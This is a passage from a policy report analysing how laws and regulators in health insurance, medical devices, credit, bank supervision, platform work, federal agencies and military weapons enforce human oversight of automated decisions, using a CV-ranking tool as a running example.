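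### Action against false claims of compliance

A vendor that claims to follow a standard and doesn't may break the law even if the standard is voluntary. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In 2014 it alleged that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, had skipped its promised annual rechecks in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The case is a useful precedent for AI audits because the FTC acted against the certifier.

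In the EU, the law on unfair commercial practices bans traders outright from displaying a quality mark without authorisation, or from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved their product. That ban protects consumers, so the employer, as a business, would have to rely on the rules against misleading advertising between businesses, or on its contract. A rival vendor may also be able to sue under national competition law, and has a strong motive to do so.

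Taking action against false claims appeals to enforcers because they don't have to decide how good the oversight was. If a vendor advertises an "ISO 42001 certified CV tool", an investigator can show that such certificates don't cover products. If a company publicly promises that "a person reads every application", an investigator could use logs to disprove it. "Designed with human oversight in mind" is a much safer claim for the company because it means so little. Strict enforcement against false claims may therefore push companies towards vaguer ones.

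### Standards in negligence and product liability

When a court uses a standard to judge whether a vendor took reasonable care, having followed the standard usually helps the vendor, and a vendor that ignored it will have to explain why, but neither compliance nor noncompliance is conclusive.

Courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own level of care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner of these two liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. An employer that gives its recruiters 84 seconds because everyone else does could be held liable for the same reason.

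The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies, through national implementing laws, to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court must presume the defect if she shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

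Article 14 will apply from August 2028 to a hospital pump that uses AI to set drug doses, if the pump counts as a high-risk system. A patient who received an overdose from a pump that nurses couldn't stop quickly could then argue that the breach of Article 14 makes the pump presumptively defective. If overdoses are typical of that defect, the court would also presume that the defect caused the overdose. Breaching a voluntary standard triggers neither presumption, although the patient could still use the breach as evidence. Following a voluntary standard isn't a complete defence for the manufacturer.

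This is of little help to the applicant in 412th place. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover a lost job opportunity, and its recitals say that discrimination by itself doesn't create liability. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

### The objection that private committees write the law

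If a cited standard settles how much oversight satisfies Article 14, its drafters have a great deal of influence over the rights of job applicants, patients and borrowers. This issue became harder to avoid when the Court held in *James Elliott* that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Many of the AI Act's duties involve fundamental rights, and an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Governing AI Through Standards* (2025) argues that handing choices about such rights to private bodies raises serious problems of legitimacy.

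Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the JTC 21 committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 23 people (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. These figures come from a critic and count seats rather than measure influence. Still, 13 people spread over several working groups can't follow every draft, whereas a company can pay someone to do so full time.

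Voting puts outsiders at a further disadvantage. In slides for a January 2026 seminar (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), ETUC notes that votes go through the national bodies and that it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 members. It describes its right to give an opinion as nice to have but with "limited teeth". The AI Act's recital, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, says only that balanced representation should be "encouraged".

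People affected by a standard may also have to pay to read it. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal (C-588/21 P) and found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. The applicant or her union can use that ruling to ask the Commission for EN 18286. The ruling is much less certain to get them the draft oversight standard, which the Commission hasn't cited. It also left copyright in standards in place, so the right to read a standard doesn't include the right to republish it.

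Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission had told the group that it wasn't responsible for the process or its outcomes, which the European Ombudsman (2025) found "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". In November 2026 she closed the case without finding maladministration but asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, 2026), though neither outcome changes who can vote.

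The standards bodies reasonably reply that writing testable requirements takes technical knowledge that legislatures rarely have. *Bridging legislation and innovation*, by Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, describes standards as key to making the Act work. CEN-CENELEC stress that the public enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 outside partner and liaison organisations that can comment in JTC 21, including ETUC, ANEC and the network of European equality bodies. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) adds that transparency is part of a code of conduct that binds every participant. The bodies also sell standards to pay for their work, so they would need other funding if access were free.

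These arguments are convincing for log formats and the behaviour of a stop button. They are weaker when a clause decides how many bad rankings recruiters may miss, or how much risk a vendor may leave to its customers, because technical expertise doesn't settle those questions. The Commission's check before citation is a safeguard, but where the Act says only "appropriate and proportionate", the Commission has little to check the clause against. ETUC's slides list workforce allocation among the subjects that employers and unions should negotiate rather than leave to standards. Deciding how many recruiters to assign to 600 applications a day looks like a good example.

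## Checking the rules in health care, finance and employment

The AI Act doesn't specify how many people an organisation must assign to oversight or what they must look at before a decision takes effect. Lawmakers have set more specific rules in a few sectors, notably health insurance and app-based work. Most of these rules don't cover the CV tool, but they are worth checking first for any system they do cover, because some already apply while Article 14 does not yet.

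### Clinicians and denials of care

US health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. In California they denied about a quarter of all claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Since January 2025, *California Senate Bill SB1120* (2024) has barred insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

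This is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, but a routine sign-off doesn't satisfy it, because the law specifies what the clinician must consider. The ban covers denials, delays and changes, so it seems insurers can still let software approve treatment. A similar rule for hiring would let the CV tool send interview invitations by itself, but a recruiter would have to make every rejection, so someone would have to read even the CV ranked 412th.

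The law firm Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management* concludes that the law appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment. The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it includes software too simple to count as AI. Insurers must disclose how they use these tools, check their performance periodically and open them to inspection. A tool can't base its result solely on data about groups of patients.

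Two state departments enforce the law, one for health plans and one for other health insurers. The health plan regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a plan that breaks the law wilfully commits a crime. Patients can also ask the state for an independent medical review of a denial, and the insurer has to follow the result. The rejected job applicant has much less recourse, since no authority can order the employer to interview her.

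Health plans are also subject to a voluntary standard from NCQA, a private accrediting body, which expects them to have suitable clinicians review denials based on medical necessity. A plan that ignores this standard can lose its accreditation. That may matter to the employers who buy its insurance, but it doesn't get a patient the treatment she was denied.

Other states have chosen different wording. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. Nebraska prohibits insurers only from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. This wording encourages token human review, as does the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

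None of these laws sets a minimum review time. An investigator in California would have to show that the clinician didn't really consider the patient's records, most likely by using logs of which files she opened and for how long. State laws also don't apply to many patients' health plans. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves, and it displaces most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older people.

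### Medicare Advantage and the lawsuits over fast denials

Under federal Medicare Advantage rules, an insurer must base a decision about medical necessity on the individual patient, and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. CMS, the federal agency in charge, explained in 2024 that insurers may use algorithms to help make these decisions but can't deny care because of a prediction that ignores the patient's condition. CMS can fine an insurer that breaks the rules, stop it from enrolling new members or end its contract.

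The best-known dispute concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer relied on nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps with care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

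naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to internal documents. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days left them less than five hours of leeway. Some managers at the Polish job centres similarly discouraged overrides. Requiring a clinician to make the decision achieves little if the clinician's employer punishes disagreement with the software.

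The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% isn't the tool's error rate, though people often quote it as such. The pattern was less extreme across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. They denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Even if the unchallenged denials were right far more often than the appealed ones, a right of appeal evidently leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

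In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but it let the contract claims proceed. This was partly because the insurer had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore rely on the insurer's description of its oversight, much as an employer could rely on a good purchase contract with the CV tool's vendor. Since then, UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information. The case was still pending in late September 2026, and Humana, which also used nH Predict, faced a similar case.

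Cigna is defending a separate lawsuit in California over a system called PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that it let doctors deny claims in batches, with more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, a single recruiter could confirm all 600 of the day's rankings in 12 minutes. Cigna has described PxDx as a simple sorting tool rather than AI and said that it concerns payment for care patients have already received. In March 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue, and Potter still listed it as active in September 2026.

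If the allegation about speed is true, it would be strong evidence under a law like California's, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. An 84-second review is much harder to judge, because the time alone doesn't show whether the reviewer read the one test result that matters or was waiting for the page to load.

### Software that helps doctors decide

The rules on denials govern insurers. The software that doctors use to diagnose and treat patients may instead count as a medical device, and in the US that can depend on whether the doctor is able to check its advice. Under a 2016 law, software falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules if it meets all of these conditions:

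- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

A program that recommends an antibiotic could pass if it shows the doctor the lab results and the guideline behind its choice. It would probably fail if it only displayed "antibiotic B, 87% confidence". A program that reads chest X-rays is a device no matter how well it shows the basis for its results, because it analyses images.

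The test gives vendors a reason to design for human review, since a product that passes avoids FDA regulation as a device. But the FDA looks at the software's design and intended use, and passing doesn't oblige any doctor to read the explanation. A hospital could buy the antibiotic program and give its doctors ten seconds per patient without affecting the program's status. The exemption is therefore open to the same abuse as a rule that accepts a recruiter's nominal review, except that here the vendor benefits and the hospital creates the problem.

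The FDA explains its reading of the test in non-binding guidance. In the 2022 version, it said software for emergencies would usually remain a device because a doctor facing an urgent decision may not have time to review a recommendation independently. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, and vendors of such software need to check the current version. If a company sells software as exempt when it isn't, the FDA can send a warning letter, seize the product or go to court for an injunction or penalties.

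For software that does count as a device, the FDA publishes a list of recognised consensus standards. A manufacturer can declare that its product conforms to one of them instead of submitting all the underlying evidence on that point. Using a standard is voluntary, but a device that doesn't conform as declared is "adulterated" under federal law, which makes it illegal to sell. Falsifying the declaration is also an offence.

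One of the recognised standards, IEC 62366-1, covers usability and requires the manufacturer to identify situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, then test whether users can handle them. For a drug pump, that could mean watching nurses try to stop an overdose. This is much closer to testing oversight than checking that a stop button exists. The nearest equivalent for the CV tool would be AESIA's forced error mode.

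EU medical-device law contains no general duty of human oversight either. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by an outside body. National authorities can restrict or withdraw an unsafe device, and each state sets its own fines. Manufacturers that follow EN ISO 14971, a harmonised standard on risk management, are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Article 14 of the AI Act is due to add oversight requirements in August 2028. That could change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 that the Act should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

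### A borrower's right to human intervention

The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a right that applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported.

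Under Article 18, the right arises whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- put her own point of view to the lender;
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

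The word "involves" removes most of the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, because the borrower has the right whenever a computer processed her data for the assessment, even if a clerk signed off on it. The lender must tell her about the right. If it rejects her, it must also tell her that the assessment was automated and how to contest it.

Under these rules, the borrower in the SCHUFA case could have gone directly to the lender that refused her, pointed out the entries she thought were wrong and asked for a review. The lender would have needed an explanation of the score, so it would have had a reason to demand one from SCHUFA before agreeing to use its scores.

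The review is the weak part because Article 18 doesn't specify who should carry it out, how long the lender may take, or whether the reviewer needs the authority to approve the loan. A lender might run the same data through the same model and have an employee sign the result. That would be hard to defend because the directive calls the right "human intervention", but a national authority or court may have to decide.

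Penalties depend on national law, and authorities may publish them unless that would seriously jeopardise financial markets or cause disproportionate damage. Because the rules come from a directive, the borrower relies on her country's implementing law and needs to check that it is in force. The AI Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, and lenders now have until December 2027 to comply. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the extra time.

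The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, but lenders generally don't have to let applicants request a human review.

### How bank examiners give guidance force

The main US document on overseeing banks' models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is explicitly non-binding. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

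The guidance's closest equivalent to human oversight is "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine a model and get it changed where necessary. They need to know enough to find the problems, be independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. The guidance also describes comparing a model's predictions with what later happened. A bank can do this for the loans it makes, since it eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but it doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have. Similarly, an employer doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

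Non-binding guidance can still have a strong effect on banks because supervisors examine them regularly and can act without first winning a court case. Most banks would rather fix a model than argue about whether the guidance is binding. An examiner might ask for a list of the bank's models, read the validation reports and interview the people who wrote them. If she finds a weakness, she can record it as a matter the board has to address, and come back to check. Poor findings can lower the bank's confidential rating, which can make it harder to get approval for a merger or new branches. If the bank still does nothing, the regulator can issue a formal order and, in serious cases, a fine.

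Banks and their service providers relied heavily on the 2011 guidance, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an account by the law firm Orrick. The new version is deliberately weaker, stating that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". However, a footnote says regulators can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

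If a bank's validation team reports to the head of lending and has never got a model changed, an examiner can no longer criticise the bank simply for lacking effective challenge. The examiner would have to connect the weakness to a broken law or a danger to the bank. That may be easy after large losses, but oversight is supposed to prevent such losses.

The guidance also gives borrowers little protection, because it defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly rejects 200 good applicants a year might cost a large bank almost nothing. Those applicants would have to rely on anti-discrimination or consumer law.

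The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's bulletin issuing the same guidance, withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI. In the meantime, examiners have less written guidance to cite, and none of it covers generative AI or AI agents.

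In insurance, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and more than 20 states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, with controls that reflect, among other things, how far humans are involved in the final decision. The bulletin creates no new penalties, so regulators rely on existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices and on examinations, in which they can ask to see the programme, test results and vendor contracts. An insurer without a programme may not have broken any law, but it will struggle to persuade an examiner that its decisions comply with existing law.

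### Human decisions for people who work through apps

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), contains the strictest staffing rule in these sectors. It covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, that use automated systems to organise people's work, whether those people are employees or self-employed.

Article 10 of the directive requires a platform to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. An authority could therefore compare the number of reviewers with the number of decisions directly, whereas under Article 26 of the AI Act it would have to interpret "support" to include adequate staffing. If the 84-second figure came from a platform covered by the directive, the platform would have to explain why two people were sufficient.

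Article 10 also protects the overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A target like naviHealth's, where staff who strayed from the prediction faced discipline, would be very hard to reconcile with that protection. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, it must change the system or stop using it where necessary.

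Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account or take an equally harmful decision. The directive doesn't define what counts as a human decision, and it expressly requires competence and authority only of the overseers, not of whoever takes this decision. A platform could therefore argue, as Uber did, that two employees approved each deactivation. The Amsterdam appeal court required proof that the reviewers' involvement was more than a formality, and that requirement would be a good answer to the argument.

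Article 11 gives workers an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and a contact person with the authority to discuss it. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", an awkward phrase that could refer to the original decision. If it does, a worker who asks for a review on day ten could get a reply on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

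Article 11 doesn't apply to people classed as "business users" under the EU's separate rules for online platforms. That may exclude some self-employed workers who sell their services to consumers, so a driver's lawyer would need to check the driver's status early.

Data protection authorities enforce the articles on algorithms as far as they concern data protection, and the GDPR's higher maximum fine applies to breaches of those articles. It is unclear whether having enough reviewers is a data protection matter, so labour authorities could also end up doing some of the enforcement. Workers can claim compensation, unions can bring cases in support of them, and courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Access to evidence may matter more than the size of the fines, since much of the Uber litigation was about getting information from the company.

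In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The fine was 165 times Foodinho's €5 million fine. The regulators acted before the directive's deadline, so the fine must rest on other law, presumably the GDPR. The fine suggests that authorities are willing to punish a lack of human involvement severely when the company is large and people lose their income because of the decision.

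### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on EUobserver reporting. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

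The delay matters because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company by itself. A courier in Berlin can't sue her platform for having too few reviewers until Germany passes a law that requires enough of them. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and she may still rely on the GDPR if a decision about her was fully automated. A courier in Milan already has the new rights in law, though perhaps not in practice.

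The Commission can take countries that miss a directive's deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers, more than three years after the directive's deadline. Such fines go to the EU budget, so they don't compensate couriers left unprotected by a country's delay.

Passing a law on time doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Spain had already adopted a "Riders' Law" on the employment status of delivery workers. Researchers writing in Social Europe found that a year after it took effect, authorities had enforced no penalties against the company in the study, although labour inspectors and even middle managers knew about the problems. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws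 as they implement the directive.

### Which of these rules reach the CV tool

In the example as it stands, none of them does. The employer isn't insuring anyone's health, selling a medical device, lending money or running a platform. It remains subject to the GDPR now and the AI Act from December 2027. (New York City does have a law on hiring tools, but it is about bias audits and notices, not human oversight.)

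| Rule | Who enforces it | What a breach can lead to | When it would reach a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Two state departments | Penalties for each failure, prosecution if a health plan's breach is wilful | Never |
| Medicare Advantage rules | CMS | Fines, a freeze on new members, loss of the contract | Never |
| US medical-device law | FDA | Seizure, injunctions, penalties | Never |
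| EU Consumer Credit Directive | National authorities | Penalties under national law | Never |
| US bank guidance | Bank regulators | Nothing, unless the bank also broke a law or acted unsafely | If the employer is a large bank, and then only weakly |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Data protection and other national authorities | Fines up to the GDPR maximum, compensation | If the employer is a digital labour platform |

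At a large American bank, a CV-ranking tool might fit the guidance's definition of a model, unless it used generative AI. The bank could reasonably class the tool as immaterial, because a bad hiring decision rarely threatens a bank's finances, and an examiner would then have little reason to look at it.

By contrast, a delivery platform that used the tool to screen 600 would-be couriers a day would have to tell applicants, before selection started, that it used the tool, what data the tool considered and how much weight the tool gave the main factors. It couldn't use the tool to infer applicants' health, ethnic origin or emotional state. These rules expressly cover recruitment.

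The right to a human review in Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive probably doesn't cover rejected applicants, because it protects people "performing platform work" and they haven't performed any. An applicant could argue that the directive's definition of automated decision-making includes decisions about recruitment. The platform could reply that the drafters explicitly included applicants in the articles on data and information, and would have done the same in Article 11 if they had meant to cover them. A courier who has worked for one day can therefore demand written reasons for losing her account, while a rejected applicant may have to rely on the GDPR to have a person review her application.

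## Checking the rules in government, the military, transport and machinery

Insurers, banks and delivery platforms answer to an outside authority, but when a government department or an army uses AI, the same government often writes the oversight rule, runs the system and decides whether to switch it off. Outside authorities have a much larger role in transport and machinery, where some products need their approval before sale.

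### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies must follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. Its main safeguards cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as jobs and housing. For each high-impact use, an agency has to:

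- test the system before deployment and assess its impact, with a review by someone at the agency who didn't help develop it;
- monitor it for harmful effects, including through periodic human review where feasible;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
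- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use didn't meet these requirements by 3 April 2026, the agency had to stop it safely. But the memorandum doesn't define "suitable" oversight, and the agency makes the first judgement about its own compliance, so this rule may not be tougher than a fine in practice.

An agency also has several ways to keep a system running without meeting the requirements. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Officials can also decide that a use isn't high-impact, even if the memorandum lists it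 as presumed high-impact.

Agencies have barely used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact. Agencies more often decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. They reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, of which 12% were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four that kept the label.

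Compliance in April was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired or pulled back four others. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), analysts criticised the border agency for downgrading an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleting the safeguards it had recorded. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" although it had been operational since September 2025. Ten months of use seems too long for a pilot of limited duration.

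ICE also uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and match them against a database. In January, FedScoop reported that ICE was using it before finishing the impact assessment. That didn't breach memorandum M-25-21, because the deadline was still months away. The memorandum also has no equivalent of the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches.

### The CV tool in a federal agency

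Pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed high-impact, so a federal agency that bought the CV tool would seem to need all the safeguards. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result.

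That description fits a recruiter who reads each CV and forms her own view. It probably doesn't fit two recruiters with 84 seconds per application, but the agency decides whether their review was independent. If the agency decides the review was independent, it no longer has to test the tool or monitor its effects, so it may not find out if the recruiters are approving whatever the tool suggests. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive.

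OPM adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, and M-25-21 states that AI can be high-impact with or without such oversight. Homeland Security was more cautious about its own hiring. In January 2026, ICE introduced a résumé-screening tool, which the department classed as high-impact. ICE had retired the tool by late July.

Some agencies may not have enough staff for the oversight they promise. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. M-25-21 could allow that, since it doesn't require a person to approve every decision, but a department still needs people to handle appeals.

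### What enforcement means when the state polices itself

OMB can demand reports and has considerable influence over agencies' budgets, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for agencies that ignore the memorandum. When someone questioned whether OMB could order agencies to stop using non-compliant AI under the memorandum's 2024 predecessor, OMB (2024) replied that its statutory powers supported such an order. However, OMB might not use those powers against a department whose work the White House supports.

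Inspectors general, who audit agencies from inside the government, provide some independent scrutiny. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better and set up a governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Congress's audit office, GAO, also makes recommendations on agencies' AI duties, but agencies can disagree with them, as OMB has.

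Outsiders have fewer ways to check whether agencies follow the rules. M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a traveller can't sue just because an agency skipped an impact assessment. The published inventories may help her find out that a system exists, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies write these themselves and aren't always sure what to report. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* says that entries are typically a single sentence and that there is generally no real public consultation.

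She may still be able to challenge the decision itself. Someone who loses a benefit can often appeal, a rejected applicant can complain of discrimination, and the Constitution requires fair procedures in some cases. In 2016, a federal court in Idaho held that the state's formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was unreliable enough to violate due process. The claimants won because of the formula's effect on them and didn't need an AI oversight rule.

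### Canada's rule on who makes the final decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific about when a person has to decide. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using a covered system. The score places the system in one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

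The directive also requires departments to publish the assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. Outsiders can therefore read the score and check whether the department drew the right conclusion from it, which is more than M-25-21 allows.

The scoring has a weakness because departments answer the questionnaire themselves. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum impact score, but a department that reports enough safeguards gets a 15% reduction. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision, though good safeguards may justify that.

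The directive is government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, oversees compliance. A person who loses a benefit can ask the Federal Court to review whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. A breach of the directive might support their case but doesn't guarantee that they will win.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means in the US military

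The main US rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense order. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

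The US Defense Department's rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is mainly a design requirement, and people often think it is stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the department's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The department updated the directive in 2023 but kept the wording on human judgment. If a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a given area within an hour, she has arguably exercised judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit, even though nobody approves the individual target.

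Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* objects that neither version of the US policy makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate". One practical defence of the vagueness is that a missile interceptor may have seconds to react, while a strike on a building may allow hours. But a reviewer can't measure compliance against so vague a standard. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, so even the scope is disputed.

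The procedure is more specific than the wording. Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. According to Breaking Defense, a working group from several of the department's offices takes part in this review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists exemptions for some mainly defensive weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks on a base. High-level officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

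### Enforcement through the chain of command

If a programme office skips the review, its superiors can halt the programme or discipline the officers responsible. Disobeying a lawful order is an offence under military law. Directive 3000.09 may be more enforceable within the department than many civilian rules, because commanders can act without first winning a lawsuit.

Outsiders have almost no way to start that process. They usually don't know which weapons went through review, and American courts rarely hear claims from civilians the military injures in combat abroad. The law of war applies to every weapon, and a commander who deliberately attacks civilians can face prosecution, but prosecuting an officer who trusted a faulty target list would be much harder.

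The department can also rewrite its own directive, and political pressure currently favours speed. A June 2026 presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command devoted to autonomous weapons.

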